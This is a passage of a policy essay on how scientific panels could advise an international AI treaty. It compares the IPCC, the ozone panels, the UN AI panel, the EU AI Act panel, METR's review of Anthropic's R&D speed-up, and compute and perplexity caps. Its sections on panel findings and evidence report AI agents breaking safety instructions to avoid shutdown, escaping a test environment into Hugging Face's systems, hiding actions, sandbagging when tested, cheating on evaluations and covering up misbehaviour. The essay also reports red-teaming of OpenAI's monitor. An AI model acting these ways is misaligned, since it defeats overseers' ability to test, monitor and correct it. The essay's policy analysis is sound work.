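The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and even the fastest schedules would deliver only the physical science report by then. The reports on impacts and mitigation could still inform the political decisions at the end of the year, but only under options 1 and 4.

For the sixth session in a row, governments could not agree on a timetable, and they also failed to agree on a budget. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting and called it a "profound disappointment" (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026)). The talks resumed online, and early on 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027, which averted a funding crisis at the end of the month. They put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. In its press release, the IPCC described encouraging signals. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called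 the release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)).

Skea had warned in April that the reports would be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. They will now almost certainly miss that deadline. The governments that wanted a later date may get it without persuading the others, because the timetable needs consensus and one persistent objector can block a faster one.

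The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem by requiring a review at least every four years, so the parties don't have to agree each time that another assessment is due. An AI agreement could do the same with a shorter interval and guarantee the panel's budget for the whole period.

### Seven years in AI

An AI panel on the schedule of the IPCC's sixth assessment would have started work in 2015, two years before researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its main reports would have appeared in 2021 and 2022, and its synthesis in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Its next synthesis would be due in 2029. Parties that reviewed a compute threshold every year would therefore make most of their decisions using evidence about models no longer in use.

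The IPCC spends most of its time choosing authors, reading tens of thousands of papers, writing several very long reports and waiting for governments to agree on the schedule. The two rounds of review take only about four months, and the session to approve the summary lasts a week. When governments asked a narrower question, about 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC answered in less than three years.

AI could reduce the time the IPCC needs to review research. Buck and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents carry out systematic reviews in hours instead of months, and they expect that people used to such tools may come to see a cycle of five to seven years as obsolete. But they also argue that the IPCC exists to produce both an accurate account of the science and a consensus that governments regard as legitimate. Software that summarises papers cannot resolve disagreements over wording between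 governments such as Saudi Arabia and Saint Lucia.

A panel that wrote 30 pages a year on a few questions could probably keep outside review, and perhaps government approval too. But annual approval would give governments a chance each year to delete a warning, and a warning about a model already in training might be needed before the session. The parties could let the experts publish urgent findings on their own authority and submit only the annual summary for approval. Governments could then dismiss the urgent findings more easily, since they would have had no part in writing them.

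## AI panels at work in 2026, and the powers they lack

The UN's scientific panel on AI already works at about this pace. It published its first report four months after its members first met and a short brief on a single incident twelve weeks later, and no government approved the wording of either. Governments also get expert advice on AI from the International AI Safety Report and from a scientific panel that helps enforce the European Union's AI Act. Of the three, only the EU panel can oblige an authority to respond to its findings, and that authority may decide to take no action.

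### The UN panel's mandate and members

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the panel must report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can write thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Like the IPCC, it reviews existing research and may not prescribe policy. The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's work.

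More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the United States and China have two each. Members serve as individuals, although the panel's *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

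The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The UN does not review or approve its findings. The report represents a "broad consensus", so no member has to agree with every point. Unlike the ozone panels, which must include minority views, the UN panel recorded none, so governments can't tell which findings panel members disputed.

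### What the panel found on safety

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them.

The tests are part of the trouble. The best models now correctly answer about 95% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36% in 2023. Once several models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is the most capable. Some models may also have memorised the answers during training. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, so government experts mainly see the results those companies choose to share.

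Models may also be able to recognise when someone is testing them. The panel warned that a model could then score below its true ability on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not a person told it to. This weakens Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe if it fails a test of dangerous knowledge, because the argument assumes the score reflects what the model can do.

AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that some already do. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions in ways that kept them from being shut down. Existing oversight does not reliably catch a model that hides its abilities, and adding a human reviewer at the end of an agent's work does not automatically improve the outcome. Testing agents one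 at a time cannot reveal dangers that arise only when several interact.

According to the report, the best score on CyberGym, a computer security test in which agents reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers can use the same abilities. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can remove its safeguards and the developer can do almost nothing to stop them.

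The panel was much less sure about biological weapons. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop engineered pathogens, but said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of this danger. The parties to an AI treaty would probably want to know the extent of the danger before they wanted answers to most other questions.

In the UN panel's announcement of its report (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true but gives governments little guidance, because a government that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten could accept it, and so could one that puts the chance at one in a million. The UN panel gave no confidence level or probability, though the IPCC would attach one or the other to a finding like this.

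Some of the panel's claims also have less evidence behind them than their wording suggests. The panel cited no source in its main paragraph on loss of control. It later cited a 2015 paper for its statement that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped. The statement is probably right, but a paper that old cannot show what developers could do in 2026. The panel also came close to prescribing policy by writing that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems.

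### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. The panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, agents would be able to complete tasks roughly three to eight times as long by the next report.

The thematic briefs let the panel respond sooner. It published the first on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release about the brief, Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that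 allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

The panel offered two readings of the incident. The obvious one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Companies could fix the first problem by securing their test environments, but that would help much less against agents that can understand safeguards and plan around them.

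The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable. This assessment is more useful to governments than the general statement about guarantees because it starts from a real event, and governments can ask which explanation fits that event better.

### A definition that leaves out the developers

Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, objects to the UN panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which mentions neither objectives nor design. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares it with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes an AI system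 as "designed to operate" with some autonomy.

Salvaggio thinks these omissions make AI look like something that simply exists, and draw attention away from the people who decide what it does. For example, the panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering their users. Salvaggio answers that companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened this habit, then released them.

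Salvaggio is right about the definition, but the rest of the report is less evasive than he suggests. The panel said that private firms make many decisions about safeguards and release, and he quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. He also complains that the panel relied on test scores without acknowledging the limits of what they measure, but it discussed several of their weaknesses in the same chapter. In its September brief, the panel named training methods as a possible cause of the breach, which puts at least some of the responsibility on developers.

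The wording would matter more in a treaty, because a control measure has to bind somebody. Governments can impose a duty on the company that trains a learning system (the "provider" in the AI Act), but not on the system itself.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned a different kind of assessment. The UK asked Bengio to chair it, and he and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

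Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a representative to a panel that advises Bengio as the report develops. The writers had full discretion over the content. Under the procedures summarised in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), they should say where and why experts disagree and work towards a consensus, and they can note any remaining dissent.

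Unlike delegates to the IPCC, the advisers cannot block a sentence. But because governments have not approved the wording, they can disown it more easily.

No government has to respond to the report. Its influence is clearest in the work of the UN panel, which cited it for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel also drew on it for what both call the evidence dilemma, in which governments can act before they have good evidence or wait for it and perhaps act too late.

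Bengio chairs this report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel, so governments should not count agreement among the three as three independent opinions.

### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Commission appointed the 60 members of its scientific panel on 1 June 2026, for two years. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires at least four-fifths of the members to come from the EU or associated countries such as Norway. All members must be independent of AI providers.

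According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's class of models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also add a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

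Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the panel suspects that the model can break into hospital networks. The panel can send an alert only if at least 31 of its 60 members vote for it, and the alert must include their reasons and the relevant facts. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide what to do.

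If the AI Office decides to act, the Commission can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and request safety measures. It can also classify the model as posing systemic risk, which would require the company to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The AI Office can instead close the alert. The regulation does not require it to explain why, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for data.

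This procedure lets experts deal with a single model that a threshold has missed. It doesn't take the months that the parties to the Montreal Protocol need to change a limit for everyone.

The panel has less power over data. The member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company if at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, agrees. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it approves, only the member in charge and the contributors to the task, normally two people, may see the company's answer. If an alert depended on such documents, most members would have to vote on it using their colleagues' account of what the documents say.

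In its first six months, the panel had good reason to be alarmed. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and AI that helps to improve itself. It then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work but mentions no qualified alert.

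An alert would have added little in this case because the AI Office was already investigating. The power to issue alerts will matter more when the panel wants action and the office prefers to wait.

The AI Office's power to act on an alert is also in some doubt. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it doesn't, the office might have no legal power to respond when the panel warns about such a model.

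### Who has to respond to each panel

The ozone panels are included below for comparison.

| Body | Can it obtain data? | Can it set off a procedure? | Does it advise on a binding threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | No, it reviews existing research | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No, it reviews existing research | No | No |
| EU panel | It can ask, but the AI Office may refuse | Yes, the AI Office must consider its alerts | Yes, on which models belong in the systemic-risk class |
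| Ozone panels | They can question governments that request exemptions | Yes, the parties must use their reports in regular reviews | Yes, on limits for controlled chemicals |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports to nearly every government, but it serves no treaty, so no limit on AI depends on its findings. It presented its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after publishing it. Governments, companies and researchers exchange views at the Dialogue, which has no power to regulate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities there, according to IISD, a research institute that covers sustainable development. The panel's next annual report will go to a second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

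If the panel concluded in that report that nobody can reliably control models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the delegates in New York could discuss the finding without acting on it. If the ozone panels reached a comparable conclusion about a chemical already under the Montreal Protocol, the parties would have to consider it at their next review and could adopt an adjustment.

The lack of a treaty may also explain some of the UN panel's freedom. Governments have less reason to fight over a sentence that creates no obligation. The panel's independence is therefore weak evidence that experts could keep control of their text if binding limits on AI depended on it. The ozone panels are better evidence, because they write their own full reports even though treaty parties use those reports to set limits.

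A treaty panel would also need a wider mandate. Resolution 79/325 bars the UN panel from military matters, and the panel interprets this as excluding military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technologies. The United States and China would be unlikely to limit their most capable models on the advice of experts who are not allowed to consider how armed forces would use those models.

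Some governments want to go further. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and campaigners and researchers have urged the EU to back it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The United States opposes international regulation because it expects such rules to hold back innovation. If it stays out, a new body would have to work without the country that hosts many of the leading developers.

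## What an AI panel could measure, and who would draw the conclusion

Even if the United States joined an AI agreement, the agreement's experts would depend on evidence held by companies. Scientists could detect hidden CFC-11 production because factories can't keep the gas from escaping into the air, and the test ban's data centre receives signals from its main stations without requesting them. An AI panel would have to request most of its evidence, often from the company under suspicion.

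### Who holds the evidence

Training compute is the easiest input to define. A developer knows how many chips it used, for how long and how efficiently, so it could declare a total to its government, which would pass the figure to the panel. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company has records that inspectors can compare with the declaration. But developers don't like to reveal these numbers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the information the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

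Developers also run most capability evaluations of their own models, though a few outsiders run them too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before companies deploy them, according to *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written question and answer in the British parliament. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation before release, because the developer has the only copy of the model.

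Incident reports come from the developer whose system misbehaved and sometimes from the victim. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Public collections of incidents are a poor substitute for a duty to report. For example, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) combines a laboratory finding about encryption with real attacks on companies.

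A developer can report only the incidents it notices. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, describes a test of one developer's monitoring in its *Updates*. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found a number of new weaknesses. METR also warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A low count of incidents could therefore mean that a company's models behave well or that its monitoring is bad.

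Internal records include scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and forecasts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, and not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Such evidence can still be weak. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that the staff survey had too few respondents and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

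| Evidence | Who controls it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training compute | The developer, and a cloud company if it rents out the chips | Chip purchases, electricity use, rental records |
| Capability evaluations | Mostly the developer, with some government institutes and non-profits | Results for released models, by repeating the tests |
| Incident reports | The developer, and sometimes the victim | The victim's own logs |
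| Internal records | The developer | Almost nothing without permission or a legal power to demand it |

### A training run that may have broken the cap

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors learn that a company ran 2,000 chips for 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, and that each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed the run would have used

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,000,000 = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

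Chips never work at full speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Without the company's logs, the inspectors assume that the run achieved between 20% and 40% of the maximum, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the technical body worked like the test ban's data centre, it would publish that range, the number of chips, the duration, and the efficiency it assumed and why. Engineers in any country could then repeat the calculation. It would also list what it could not rule out, such as a second group of chips at another site. It would not conclude that the company had exceeded the cap or that the host state had broken the treaty.

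It would be safer for the body to publish its method and let governments put in their own assumptions than to add a probability that the run exceeded the cap. If every efficiency between 20% and 40% is equally likely, that probability is 75%. But the figure depends entirely on that assumption, for which the inspectors may have no evidence, and newspapers would treat the 75% as a verdict.

The governments would then need a rule on the burden of proof, because the same evidence leads to different outcomes under different rules. The choice of rule also changes how long a company can safely run its 2,000 chips.

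| Rule | Outcome for this run | Longest run without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser must show that the run exceeded the cap | No breach | About 29 days |
| The more likely conclusion prevails | Breach | About 19 days |
| The host state must show that the run stayed under the cap | Breach | About 14 days |

Under the first rule, a company that reached 40% efficiency could train for 29 days and use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap, and no one could prove a breach. The company would also have a good reason to keep its logs private, because the uncertainty protects it.

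Under the third rule, the company has a reason to open its logs. If they show an efficiency of 22%, the run used 0.88 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which clears the host state. Inspectors could check the logs against the model. For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments it was trained on). A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have used roughly 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is consistent with the logs.

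Governments with military or commercial secrets in their data centres might refuse to sign a treaty with the third rule. The parties could instead agree that if a range straddles the cap, the host state must show the logs to inspectors within a fixed time. The range alone would not be a breach, but refusing to show the logs would be, and a refusal is much easier to establish.

### Why test scores are harder to read than seismograms

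The amount of compute used in a training run is a fixed quantity, even if nobody outside the company knows it, but a model's score on a dangerous task depends partly on how hard the testers try. If a model succeeds at some step in a cyberattack in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, while one who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Better instructions, extra software tools or some further training can also raise the score.

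When a model fails a test, the result shows that these testers, with this budget, did not get it to do the task. The testers have to decide when to stop trying, and their decision may determine whether the model counts as dangerous. The parties to the treaty could make results comparable between countries by fixing the number of attempts and the permitted tools in advance, but criminals would not keep to those limits.

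A model's abilities can also exceed what a test can measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Anthropic reports that METR could only estimate at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the upper end of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. If a treaty had set a threshold of 40 hours, those tasks could not have shown whether the model had reached it.

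Unlike a bomb monitored by seismometers, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as the UN panel has warned. METR looked for this in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by having AI review the model's written reasoning. It concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although the review caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident in its results, so the outside evaluation still relied partly on what the developer told it.

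Seismologists can compare a suspicious tremor with recordings of known nuclear tests and apply a rule based on the physics of explosions. But there is no agreed physical signature of a dangerous AI model, because neither compute nor electricity use reveals what a model can do.

This makes it unrealistic to give governments raw scores and leave them to interpret the results, as the test ban does with seismic data. An AI agreement would probably need technical staff to publish the scores with a full account of the effort behind them, then a panel of experts to assess what the scores imply about danger and state how confident it is. Governments would then judge compliance.

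The experts in the middle would still need good figures to assess. Five researchers at Umeå University complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete.

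The criticism is fair, but a panel that rejected all such figures would have had little to say about the newest models. The line between developers and outsiders is also not very sharp. METR is not a developer, but it does its research with access and free computing credits from the companies. The panel could have helped its readers more by stating who produced each figure, whether anyone else had repeated the measurement, and how much less confidence it had in figures that nobody else had reproduced.

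### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This was the closest thing so far to a treaty inspection of a developer's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

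The access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

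The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

If a treaty rule applied once progress exceeded 1.5 times its earlier rate, METR's main analysis would trigger it, but the analysis with all developers' models would not. Whoever chose the method would in effect decide whether the rule applied, so the parties would have to agree on a method before they saw the results.

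People also drew different conclusions from nearly the same number. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company thought the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

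The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), went further and thought the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. The disagreement was mostly about how to apply a written rule to a number very close to the threshold, so better instruments would not have settled it.

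Outsiders can't judge the matter for themselves because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the redactions meant METR could not show readers why.

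Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious argument under a treaty meant to slow AI down. But the same information is also worth a lot of money to competitors. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from the company's head for the UK and Ireland to a parliamentary committee, gives both reasons together, so a reader cannot tell which one explains any particular cut.

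Three weeks before the assessment appeared, Anthropic announced terms that give it less control over what outside evaluators publish, although METR says the company could still redact anything non-public from this assessment. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A treaty could adopt both provisions, although "model architectures" could cover much of what a panel would want to explain.

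### Two weeks to judge an attack on encryption

Outside experts can work much faster when the evidence is complete. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several cryptographers results about lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and is meant to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) followed two weeks later, on 30 November. The group was new and had 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

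The most alarming result was a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind two American encryption standards. For a fixed number of blocks in the lattice, the attack takes about n^O(log n) steps, where n is the size of each block. As n increases, the number of steps grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed it must. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. The group also estimated that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical.

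The group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, to use the highest security level they could, and to prepare to replace individual schemes quickly. It also expected the attack to improve soon. Within two weeks, governments had a finding, an account of its limits and practical advice, which is roughly what they would want from an AI panel after a surprise.

The cryptographers could work quickly because they could check a mathematical proof without entering Anthropic's offices or trusting its logs. They could not check Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers the same way, because no proof can show how hard a company looked. The group asked AI developers to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. A treaty panel would need the same details whenever a developer reported that its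 model had failed at a dangerous task.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Anthropic could publish its lattice results because they threatened nobody in practice. Five days after the group's assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery.

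Secrecy was sensible here, but it would cause trouble in a treaty. If only the United States has these findings, other governments have to take its word about how serious they are, and may suspect it of using them. Sharing them with every party, as the test ban does with its data, would give each one a new way to attack the others.

How evidence should be kept secret depends on what it contains. An American and a Chinese expert could both read a company's training logs in a guarded room and report only whether the run was under the cap. This would not be safe for a method of breaking encryption, because both experts would leave knowing the method. Instead, rival governments could each supply encrypted test messages, and the company could prove that its attack works by decrypting them without revealing how. Pathogens cannot be tested this way, because any convincing demonstration would itself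 be the weapon.

A panel can at least let others check its confidential evidence later. It could publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the file is safe to release, perhaps years later, anyone can use the code to confirm that it is the one the experts used.

Any organization that stores such files will attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and systematically probed its systems in the other, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An international panel with evidence from several rival developers would be a far more attractive target, which is a good reason to let experts inspect records at each company and take away as little as possible.

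### What a government without experts could check

A small state could repeat the compute calculation above with a pocket calculator if the technical body published its inputs. With a few engineers, it could rerun some tests on models that anyone can download, or use free software to check a proof written in a form the software can read. It could check almost nothing about an unreleased model or a redacted forecast.

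Expertise does not guarantee access to evidence, either. Britain has one of the world's strongest government testing institutes, but its parliament could not see METR's full evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment in late November. The company refused on 4 December, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) asked again the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons against publishing a document do not justify withholding it from a committee responsible for scrutiny.

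A treaty could give governments that right directly. It could also let a state without experts choose someone from an agreed list of cleared specialists to inspect the records on its behalf, much as any party to the test ban can ask the data centre's staff to study an event. The list would have to be long, because if most governments hired the same few people, their opinions would not be independent. METR, for example, already works with Britain's institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

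## How a panel could advise on thresholds and on when to relax them

A government with full access to a developer's records would still have to decide how much training to allow. Setting a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is only partly a technical decision, because the parties have to settle what the treaty should measure, how much risk goes with each value of that measure, and how much risk they will accept.

Of these, only the size of the risk is a question for experts alone. They may be able to estimate how much more dangerous a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would be than one of 10²⁴, but governments have to decide whether faster medical research is worth the extra danger, as they had to choose the 1.5°C warming target. Experts and governments both have a part in choosing the measure. Experts can say which quantities track danger and which are easy to fake, but every measure restricts some companies and countries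 more than others, so governments will want a say, as they had in setting ozone depletion potentials.

### Compute, perplexity or test scores

A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, so a cap on compute can prevent a dangerous model from being built. But a fixed cap gets weaker every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer alone cut it by a factor of about seven.

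In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick, based on perplexity. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and perplexity measures how well they do it. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

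Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a longer passage proposing common limits that developers would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki expected more transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2), but did not know what they would be. Perplexity might therefore be the right thing to measure, but nobody has yet worked out how much risk goes with each value.

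OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and society is the right judge of how much risk is acceptable.

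Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a threshold measure. More efficient training lowers a model's perplexity, so a company can't use better algorithms to build a stronger model under the same cap. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop when it falls to the limit.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. The most serious is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. It also reports that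 GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's history supports the same point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set slightly above GPT-4 in 2023 would have ruled out the unusually large GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

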